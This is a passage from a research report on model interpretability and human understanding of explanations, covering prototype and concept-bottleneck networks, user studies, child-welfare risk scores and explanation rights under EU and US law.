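The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite when the lists are identical. A distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.69, and a distance of 3 gives about 0.11. Finally, the program multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results for each species:

$$\text{score} = w_1s_1 + w_2s_2 + \dots + w_ms_m$$

The species with the highest score is the prediction. The bird version has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all.

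A related design, ProtoTree, replaces the sum with a decision tree. Each step in the tree checks whether a certain prototype appears in the photo, and classifying a bird takes up to ten steps.

The last step of either network is as transparent as a linear model or a tree. The stored patches are real photos that anyone can look at. The distance between patches is harder to understand because it is calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers as unreadable as those in Sokol and Vogt's example. Two patches may be close because of their color, shape, texture or background. A reader who sees two red throats side by side will probably assume that redness is the reason, but the display doesn't show whether it is.

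### How a concept bottleneck model works

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether each concept on a named list is present, for example whether a bird has a slender beak. It then predicts the species from those estimates alone, often with a weighted sum. If the model wrongly detects a black wing, a user can correct that entry and get a new prediction. Researchers call this correction an intervention.

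Only the second stage is transparent here, not the concept detector. The developer named one of the detector's outputs "slender beak", but the detector may be responding to something else that usually appears with slender beaks.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) suggests that concepts can be much harder to recognize than the species they are used to explain. The researchers trained simple detectors for the concepts in a standard set of bird photos, and scored how well each detector ranked photos that contained its concept above photos that did not. They scored species the same way, using the model being explained. After an adjustment for how rare the concepts and species were, the median score was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. If species are much easier for a network to recognize than beaks, it might in effect recognize the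 species first and infer the beak from that. Its explanation would then have the order of reasoning backwards. The concept detectors were linear models on top of a general-purpose image network, so a network trained specifically on the concepts might do better.

### Can people tell when the network is wrong?

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, in 19 studies with 50 people each. The participants came from Mechanical Turk and knew little about machine learning. The researchers hid the species names so that participants had to use the explanations.

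In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one.

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions that people accepted | 73.2% | 66.0% | 50% |
| Wrong predictions that people accepted | 53.6% | 62.8% | 50% |
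| Correct species picked out of four | 54.5% | 33.8% | 25% |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with both networks and both heatmap methods. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. Their conclusion fits the overreliance in the apartment experiments, but their studies had no group that judged predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, because the predictions were shown without names. Some participants may have accepted predictions by default rather than because of the explanations.

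The gap between the first two rows is more informative. ProtoPNet's explanations persuaded people about 20 percentage points more often when the prediction was correct, so they helped somewhat. With ProtoTree, the gap was only 3 points.

On the distinction task, people did best (71.2%) with GradCAM, which produces post-hoc heatmaps for an ordinary network, rather than with a network built to explain itself. The comparison isn't entirely even, because each method had its own display. To keep ProtoPNet manageable, the researchers left out most technical details and focused on the matched patches. ProtoTree's users saw all of the network's decisions except the last two, which they had to make themselves.

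ProtoTree's users could follow a decision tree, which is the transparent part of the model, but they had difficulty judging whether a prototype was present in the photo. On a simple decision tree without prototypes, participants answered 86.5% of questions correctly. Their similarity ratings, however, had almost no relationship to those of the network, whose similarity judgments are opaque (a correlation of 0.06).

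The evidence of a mismatch for ProtoPNet is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. They report rank correlations of −0.25 and −0.52, neither significant, and their wording implies that a negative value would mean agreement. The published p-values match a calculation from only ten data points, so even fairly good agreement might not have reached significance.

Participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after they learned their scores. They still preferred a model with explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2% more accurate for low-risk uses, and 10.9% more accurate for high-risk ones, before they would switch to it.

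### Do the matching parts look alike?

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of HIVE. Participants gave fine-grained ratings, which are unreliable when people disagree about what each point on a scale means. Prototypes were marked with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the network was responding to the background. HIVE also sorted the prototypes by species and did not show how strongly each one matched, whereas ProtoPNet weighs all its prototypes together by the strength of the match. The study covered only two prototype networks and one set of photos.

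Their own experiments covered six prototype networks and photos of birds, cars, and cats and dogs. Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualifying test compared pairs of prototypes from different networks and chose the ones that marked a relevant part of the subject, with "both" and "none" as options. In another test, they did the same for pairs of matches, choosing those in which the prototype and the matching region of the new photo showed the same thing. In a further test, they guessed the network's prediction.

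| Network | Prototype marks a relevant part | Prototype and match are alike | Prediction guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

TesNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that trains its prototypes to differ from one another, and ProtoPool lets several species share a prototype. No network in the study scored above 43% on similarity. Davoodi and colleagues therefore reach the same conclusion as HIVE on this point, using a method that avoids the faults they criticize.

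The test that produced the 96% for ProtoPNet was easy in one respect. Beside each of the ten best-matching prototypes, participants saw a number that stood for its species and a percentage for the strength of the match. They had read in the instructions that the AI chooses according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes are. They could therefore ignore the pictures and answer correctly by finding the number that appeared most often with high percentages. The researchers also used only photos for which the top ten prototypes led to the same prediction as the full set, which was true of just 12% of decisions for ProtoPool's bird model. The result shows that people can carry out the network's last step, much as Slack's participants could fill in a worksheet.

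A network can be accurate even when its matches look absurd, because the right prototype only has to be more similar to the image than the others are. Suppose a photo of a fox has a similarity of 0.2 to the fox prototype and 0.1 to the wolf prototype. With equal weights, the network will correctly predict a fox, although the photo doesn't look much like either prototype. Davoodi and colleagues found this in TesNet, which was about 88% accurate on seven kinds of cats and dogs with only one prototype for each, although the prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. Using so few prototypes made the explanation shorter but worse, because each one had to stand for a whole class of animals.

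### Showing several examples instead of one

Ma and colleagues, including Rudin, try to clarify what a prototype means by illustrating it with several patches. In their method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in the network's internal space instead of a single point. Every training patch inside the ball counts as equally similar to the prototype, so the display can show several of them and the reader can look for what they share.

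One example is the male ruby-throated hummingbird. ProtoPNet matches the bird's throat to a single picture of a red throat, which suggests that the color matters. The ProtoConcepts version shows several patches, which seem to have more to do with the gray head and where it meets the body. The example shows how easily one picture could lead a reader to the wrong feature, but it does not prove that ProtoPNet was also using the head, because the two versions are separately trained networks.

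The researchers tested the method on ten photos. For each photo, participants saw the strongest prototypes for the two species that the network ranked most likely, and had to say which species the network predicted. Forty-nine people used ProtoPNet and another 49 used ProtoConcepts.

People with ProtoConcepts were right 62.1% of the time, and people with ProtoPNet 51.5%. The difference was significant (p = 0.003), and the ProtoPNet group did not do significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing (p = 0.29). Extra examples seem to help, but if people guessed whenever they could not tell, even the ProtoConcepts group could tell in only about a quarter of cases. The test accounts for chance differences between people but not between photos, so a different ten photos might have given a larger or smaller gap.

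Participants using the same kind of network scored 51.5% here and 96% in the experiment by Davoodi and colleagues. The tasks differ in difficulty, since the two most likely species often look alike. But the participants who scored 96% could also use species numbers and match strengths, while the others had to judge the pictures. HIVE's participants fell in between, picking the right species out of four more than half the time with ProtoPNet. They rated each match as they went, which may have made them look more carefully.

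### How many concepts can people handle?

Named concepts avoid the ambiguity of pictures, but a model may need a lot of them. The bird version of the concept bottleneck model uses 112. Ramaswamy and colleagues show a weighted sum of 37 concepts that explains why a network labelled a photo "bedroom". A bed adds 4.2, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and sky adds 1.3, which is surprising for a bedroom.

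They tested explanations of this form with 125 people from Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw ten photos of places and ticked the concepts present in each. A program added up the scores for four kinds of place as they ticked. Another group saw no concepts, only ten example photos for each kind of place.

| Explanation | Concepts present that people noticed | Network's prediction identified | Median time per photo |
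|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 28 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46 seconds |
| Example photos | – | 60.0% | 12 seconds |

For the concept groups, the researchers filled in the third column from the ticks and took the kind of place with the highest total as the participant's answer. They had chosen only photos for which ticking every concept correctly would give the network's prediction. The program did the arithmetic, so all the mistakes came from how participants judged the photo.

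Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude, mainly from people's preferences, that explanations should have no more than 32 concepts. Offered a choice between shorter explanations and more accurate ones, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Performance gives no clear limit, because people identified the prediction about as often with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody tried the task with more than 32. But as the number of concepts rose, people got worse at noticing them and took longer.

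The study tested the form of the explanation, not a trained bottleneck model. In such a model, the network ticks the concepts and the person only has to check them. The result still matters there, because a person who overlooks two in five of the concepts in a photo is unlikely to catch every error in a long list.

### Letting people correct the concepts

Recent studies have let people change a model's concepts, which a static explanation does not allow. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports one study with experts and one with lay people. About half of the experts' interventions corrected errors, and the rest adjusted features. Lay people with an accurate model mostly made adjustments, and nearly 75% of their interventions changed whether a concept was present. They also came to recall more of the concepts. The paper concludes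 that people used the interventions to learn how the model responds.

This resembles Cheng's finding that people learned more about an admissions model by changing an applicant's details than by looking at the model's workings. Both approaches take time and effort. The paper concedes that people have to keep probing the model to find out what it is sensitive to, and that this may not be practical or obvious for everyone. Being able to recall the concepts also doesn't mean that people know when the model is wrong.

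*Clarity* (2026) tested that more directly. Participants saw only the model's displayed concepts, with supporting ones in green and opposing ones in red, and judged whether the model was correct. The experiment was meant to validate an automatic score that penalizes explanations with too many concepts or with concepts that don't belong together. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for proxies like this, backed by human data, but the score can't replace a test of whether people make better decisions with the model.

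*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) identifies a basic gap in the earlier experiments. One study with lay people found some evidence that interacting with concepts improves the joint performance of person and model, particularly when the model is not very accurate. But the study had no groups that worked without help, saw only the model's prediction, or saw the concepts but could not change them, so any benefit could have come from the prediction, the concepts or the interaction.

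### Reading brain recordings with a prototype network

The strongest medical result in favor of these networks has a similar gap. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a prototype network for electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Intensive care staff use EEG to look for seizures and similar patterns that may also harm the brain. The network sorts recordings into six categories by comparing each one with 45 stored recordings. Rudin was again one of the researchers.

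The full display shows the three closest stored recordings and how much each adds to the score. In one published example, the category is a seizure-like pattern on one side of the brain:

| Stored recording | Similarity | Weight | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest | 0.911 | 0.430 | 0.392 |
| Next closest | 0.900 | 0.371 | 0.334 |
| Third closest | 0.760 | 0.548 | 0.417 |

The recording that looks least like the patient's adds the most because it has the largest weight. A reader might not expect this, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

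The network ranked recordings slightly better than a comparable black box (average AUC 0.91 versus 0.89), which supports Rudin's view that interpretability need not reduce accuracy. But the researchers built the part that turns a recording into numbers by copying that black box without its last layer and training it further. The earlier version of the paper, *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022), acknowledges that only the final steps are interpretable. A clinician still has to infer how much the height or spacing of the waves counts toward similarity.

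Eight medical professionals, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, classified the same 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart. None was an expert in EEG or machine learning. Some had the network's help the first time and the others the second time. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it. All eight did better with help, by 11 to 39 percentage points.

That is a large gain for people doing something close to their real work, and it is hard to attribute to chance. But it does not show that the explanation was responsible, because the assisted screen showed both one stored recording for comparison and a bar chart of the network's probabilities for the six categories. Anyone who always picked the tallest bar would have matched the network's accuracy. To separate the effect of the recording from that of the probabilities, the study would have needed a group that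 saw only the bar chart.

The comments give some reason to think the bars mattered, but they don't settle the question. One participant wrote that it was "useful to have the probabilities", and another that the AI struggled most with finding a comparable EEG. But people took an average of 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without, so they were probably not just copying. The screen also left out the weights and the running total, so the experiment tested a prediction with an example beside it, without most of what makes the network transparent.

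According to a Duke University press report published by Medical Xpress (2024), participants also outperformed people who had used a similar black box in a previous study. The participants and recordings may have differed between the two studies, so this comparison can't replace a control group. Barnett and colleagues also used recordings on which experts largely agreed. They give no separate result for recordings that the network got wrong, so it is unknown whether the stored example helped anyone catch an error.

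All seven people who answered a survey afterwards felt that working with the AI had made them better at identifying the patterns. As a rough check, the three participants who had the AI's help first averaged 49% when they then worked alone, compared with 46% for the five who worked alone before seeing the AI.

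## Deployed models and what the law requires

Outside experiments, the agency or company that runs a model, rather than a researcher, decides what its staff see, and it often shows them only a score. Some of the best-documented cases come from child protection in the United States, where staff have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect.

### A linear model that staff see as a number

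For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a model to predict whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The model converts its prediction into a score from 1 to 20. It is a regression fitted with LASSO, which penalizes large weights and so pushes many of them to zero. Its developers trained it on 461 features, such as the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports about the family, and court records.

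The researchers first gave three teams of staff seven to nine past cases each, with the score but no explanation. The teams tended to ignore the score when it disagreed with their own judgment. One team said they didn't understand the score well enough to use it accurately. Another found a score surprisingly high and looked back through the family's history for the reason.

Zytek and colleagues then designed five displays to go with the score. They dropped one that showed similar past cases, because staff feared it would bias them. Thirteen screeners tried the other four on 73 case reviews, and twelve data and social scientists with no screening experience did 75.

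| Display | Screeners found it helpful | Others found it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| How much each factor raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
| Typical factor values among past cases with a given score | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| How the score would change if a factor changed | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Overall importance of each factor | 0% | 0% |

The winning display also opened by default, which may have helped it. Time probably mattered too. Cheng's participants learned a lot from changing an applicant's details, but they spent ten minutes or more doing so, whereas a screening team discusses its decision for only a minute or two.

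People without screening experience reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One wrote that they had no idea what was going on in the case, so they deferred to the model completely. Results from crowdworkers may therefore not apply to professionals.

### Risk factors that looked protective

The favorite display used SHAP to calculate each factor's contribution. For a linear model, if one ignores correlations between the features, the calculation is simple:

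$$\text{contribution} = \text{weight} \times (\text{this child's value} - \text{average value})$$

Suppose that each earlier report about a family adds 0.1 to the total, and that the average child in the data has five such reports. A child with two earlier reports gets 0.1 × (2 − 5) = −0.3. The display lists the two reports in blue, as a "protective factor", although every report raises the predicted risk. The number is correct only as a comparison with the average referred child, and a screener who forgets this could conclude that two earlier reports are reassuring. Zytek and colleagues give a similar example, in which two past referrals lower a child's score.

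Some factors puzzled screeners regardless of the comparison. One screener saw that the display showed two parents' missing dates of birth as strongly protective, "which I can't imagine is protective". The display may still have been faithful to the model. Perhaps the agency lacks these dates for families it has had little contact with, but the screener could not have learned that from the screen.

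The model also included the child's age twice, once as a number and once as a set of yes-or-no features such as "child is less than 1 year old". A baby's age band could therefore contribute a lot while the numeric age contributed almost nothing. On the display for trying out changes, users could change the age without changing the age band, so the two could contradict each other.

The researchers fixed this by merging related features and adding their contributions. They also replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings", and showed only ten factors by default because many others had weights at or near zero. Each change made the display less like the formula and more like how screeners already talked about cases. Zytek and colleagues conclude that, for these users, interpretable factors may matter more than a simple model. This agrees with Sokol and Vogt's view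 that people need to understand the features as well as the calculation.

The screeners showed almost no interest in how the model worked in general. By contrast, *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) reports that child-welfare workers who use algorithms daily strongly emphasize the need to explain them to each other and to policymakers. Both findings may be right, because someone who has to defend a tool needs to know more about it than someone who has two minutes to spend on one case.

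*Sibyl* provides good evidence about what confuses people but little about what they understood, because participants rated the displays and nobody checked whether they had read the contributions correctly. The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model was that its score agreed with their own view. The study also combined real reports of abuse with artificial values for the factors, which may have caused some of the discrepancies that screeners complained about.

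### Workers who had to guess how the tool works

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar score since 2016. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the probability that a judge will order the child's removal within two years because of serious safety problems. A call screener runs the tool and makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, the supervisor must go through an override process to dismiss the report.

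Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it relied on, even after using it daily for years. One asked the interviewer which features the tool took into account. The screen showed only a number, or a message saying whether the case had to be investigated.

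The county has published documentation about the tool online. But its designers and administrators deliberately told workers little about it, because they worried that workers who knew the details would enter data to get the score they wanted. A model can therefore be publicly documented even when the people who use it every day know little about how it works.

The workers therefore experimented. They bet on what a score would be before running the tool, and discussed surprising scores with colleagues. Some ran the tool with and without a particular family member to see how much that person's records mattered. So withholding the details did not stop workers from learning how to change a score. They often predicted scores correctly, but still saw some they could not explain. Páez would expect this of people who see only inputs and outputs, particularly when there are hundreds of features.

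The workers knew much more about what the score left out. A family might have a high score because of many earlier reports, and a screener might know that two separating parents had made most of them against each other. In one case, workers thought the score was high because it counted a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child, so they overrode it. They could question these scores because they knew the families. Knowing the model's weights would have helped them confirm that the father's records had raised the score, but they could not have learned from the weights that he was in jail.

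In *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection*, the Centre for Social Data Analytics presents Allegheny as a successful example of human-centred design. That is hard to reconcile with workers having to figure out for themselves what the tool does, unless success means better decisions rather than better understanding.

### Better decisions without reading the model

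The evidence on decisions is fairly encouraging. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the Allegheny tool reduced disparities between Black and White children, both in decisions to investigate and in removals from home. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers reduced the disparities that the tool's scores alone would have produced. The two findings are compatible because workers with the tool can be fairer than both workers without it and the tool alone.

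Neither finding shows that workers understood the tool. Administrative records contain the score, the decision and what happened to the child, but not what the worker thought the score meant. Other things may also change when an agency adopts a tool, and researchers have to rule these out before they attribute any effect to the tool. Kawakami and colleagues could learn from interviews what 13 people believed, but not whether their overrides were right.

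*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) objects that most research on people working with AI consists of isolated experiments, and argues that only long observation inside an agency reveals the effects of time pressure and limited resources. In Allegheny, for example, a supervisor may accept a score of 19 because overriding it takes effort, and a laboratory study of comprehension would miss this effect.

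*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 4,681 children in Colorado, apparently in the same county as the *Sibyl* study. The model was a LASSO logistic regression that used several hundred features. Teams could see the scores only for randomly chosen households.

When teams had access to the score, hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. A combined measure of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), but other measures were consistent with it. For example, investigators more often found injuries on the children they visited.

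The teams knew what kinds of data went into the model and what it predicted, but they got no explanation of why a score was high. They could not have looked up the formula either, because an agreement between the designers and the county keeps secret which of the publicly listed candidate features the LASSO selected. So although the model was a logistic regression, it was a black box to its users by this report's definition.

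Teams used the score without simply following it. They investigated high-scoring children no more often with the score than without it, but they made better choices about which families to investigate. Their discussion notes suggest that the score led them to consider things it did not include, such as recent changes in the family. It seems to have summarized the family's past, so the team could concentrate on the present.

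This is the strongest field evidence that people can benefit from a model whose workings they have not seen. Grimon and Mills mention information overload and suggest that simplifying a tool may work better than adding detail to it. But no team saw the reasons for a score, so they did not test whether explaining the score would help or hurt.

Even a bare score can mislead. In this trial, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, and a score of 20, the maximum, meant 48%. A 15 looks three-quarters as bad as a 20, but the risk is less than a third as high. Grimon and Mills write that workers knew the relationship was not linear. But workers seem to have discussed only the score in meetings, not the percentage beside it.

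### A published score for judges

The Public Safety Assessment is closer to Rudin's ideal. Courts in many parts of the United States use this points score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and its developers have published the points. The scale for missing a court date works like this:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge was pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
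| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 |
| Two or more missed court dates in the past two years | 4 |
| A missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

A defendant with a pending charge, a prior conviction and one recent missed court date scores 4 out of 7 on the scale for risk of missing court. The seriousness of the current charge does not affect this score. Rudin argues that a transparent model lets judges see such an omission. Researchers could test this by asking judges whether a robbery charge would give a defendant a higher score than a shoplifting charge.

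Research has concentrated on judges' rulings rather than on their understanding of the assessment. In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023), Imai and colleagues randomized whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the assessment, and found little overall effect on the judge's decisions. The study covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out. It also can't show what the judge understood, because a judge may give a score little weight despite reading it correctly, or follow it closely despite misreading it.

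### Why a formula is not an explanation in EU law

A person refused something because of a score may want a reason they can challenge. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what such a person is entitled to.

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, the firm went to court and argued that the details were a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

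CK won, but the city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, so she sued again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The firm would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the answer.

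The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the firm actually applied to the person's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, because people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The court held that neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. A firm must provide an adequate explanation even if its model is complicated.

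This makes the difference between transparency and comprehensibility a legal matter. But the court rejected *complex* formulas and did not discuss a score short enough to fit on a postcard. A lender could argue that the points in such a score are themselves a concise explanation. The experiment by Xuan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because even small models confused many participants.

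The court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. A firm can produce such a counterfactual explanation from a black box, so the judgment does not require anyone to use a transparent model. Counterfactual explanations do not guarantee understanding, since Xuan's participants often drew wrong conclusions from them too.

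The right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that an earlier judgment extended this to a credit score if another business "draws strongly" on it. The right probably wouldn't cover a decision made by a team that meets to discuss a family and uses a score as one piece of information.

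### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also covers many decisions that people make with a model's help. It regulates "high-risk" systems, including ones that assess whether people are creditworthy or eligible for public benefits. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them, such as lenders, to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to provide instructions that those organizations can understand. It does not require that loan applicants understand the system.

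Article 86 lets people affected by a decision, such as applicants, ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. They can ask if the decision was based on the system's output, significantly affects them and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Neither article requires a model that people can read from end to end.

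Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. Its date may not have moved, because it is in a different chapter from those duties. But it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, and lawyers can dispute whether it has any effect before the classification rules apply.

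The simplest models may fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, and a points score that officials wrote by hand is probably such a system. The same score would be more likely to count as AI if a program had learned the points from data.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is narrower. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, does not let the lender say only that she failed to reach the required score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute, which an agency can't withdraw.

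The official commentary on Regulation B states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against her. A notice can therefore comply with the rule by saying "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, which can leave the applicant unsure why it counted against her. Xuan's participants often made mistakes over this kind of gap, when a bar chart showed how important a factor was but not its direction.

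A fully transparent score does not even settle which reasons to give. The commentary accepts several methods. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. An invented example shows how these can disagree:

| | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
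|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Credit history | 10 | 25 | 28 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls 15 points short on credit history and 10 on income, so credit history is the first reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls 25 points short on income and 18 on credit history, so income is the first reason. Both are true of the same printed score. With twenty factors and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison could determine which reasons she is given. The comparison with people who just passed seems more useful to her, since she needs to match them.

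### Can a court judge intelligibility without testing readers?

A court can read a notice explaining a decision and check whether it identifies the data the firm used, whether its language is plain, and how long it is. An expert with access to the model can also check whether the notice's statements are true. But these checks don't show what an applicant will conclude from the notice.

The CJEU left that question to national judges. Courts often ask how an ordinary person would understand a text, and they usually answer without a survey. This saves money and works well for many contracts and advertisements. But judges are highly educated readers who have spent days on the case, and the experiments give little reason to trust such readers' impressions. For example, the data scientists on the British regulator's panel misjudged how hard clinicians would find LIME charts.

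Lenders send thousands of notices from the same template, so they could test the template once, since testing every explanation on people would be impractical. They could show a sample notice to a few dozen people like their applicants and ask which of the applicant's data counted, what change would have altered the decision, and whether the reason given was the most important one. For some questions, the right answer should be that the notice doesn't include that information. Directive 2001/83/EC already requires something similar for medicines in the EU. Package leaflets must reflect consultations with target patient groups to ensure that they are legible, clear and easy to use.

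A firm might pass such a test by choosing easy questions, or by removing so much from the notice that people could answer every question about it. A regulator would therefore have to set the questions and check the notice against the model. Even then, a good result would not show whether the decision was fair.

### Why auditors need the whole model

Most applicants can't use a published formula, but that doesn't mean nobody should have to publish one. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy*, point out that the people affected by a public system need to know how to correct false data or get a better result next time. Advice is useful to them if it concerns something they can change, such as a debt, rather than their age. A notice designed for them would omit almost everything a regulator needs.

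The Austrian case shows what can go wrong without deeper disclosure. Dun & Bradstreet's explanation was short and easy to understand, but the Vienna court saw clear signs that it was false. CK could suspect this because she had been refused despite a good score, but she could not find out what had happened. If the firm had sent her a lower score, she might have had no reason to doubt the explanation. If the law required only that people understand their notices, a firm could comply by sending an explanation that was easy to understand but false.

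Full disclosure also lets auditors find problems that no individual case reveals. An auditor with the model and the records can tell whether a lender treats two neighborhoods differently, which a single refused applicant can't. This is a practical reason to use transparent models even if applicants never read them. An auditor can test a black box by running many cases through it, but Caruana's team could read their model, so they found the asthma rule without having to guess in advance that asthma was worth testing.

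Firms object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, and agencies fear that people will manipulate their data. On the first objection, the CJEU held that a firm claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that Austria could not, as a general rule, deny access whenever a trade secret was involved. Disclosure to an auditor could similarly address Allegheny's worry about manipulation, since an auditor does not enter data about families.

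Access helps only if the person who receives it can use it. The Vienna judges needed an expert even to tell them what to ask Dun & Bradstreet for. Without an expert, a court could receive the entire formula and be no better able than CK to tell whether the firm had followed it.
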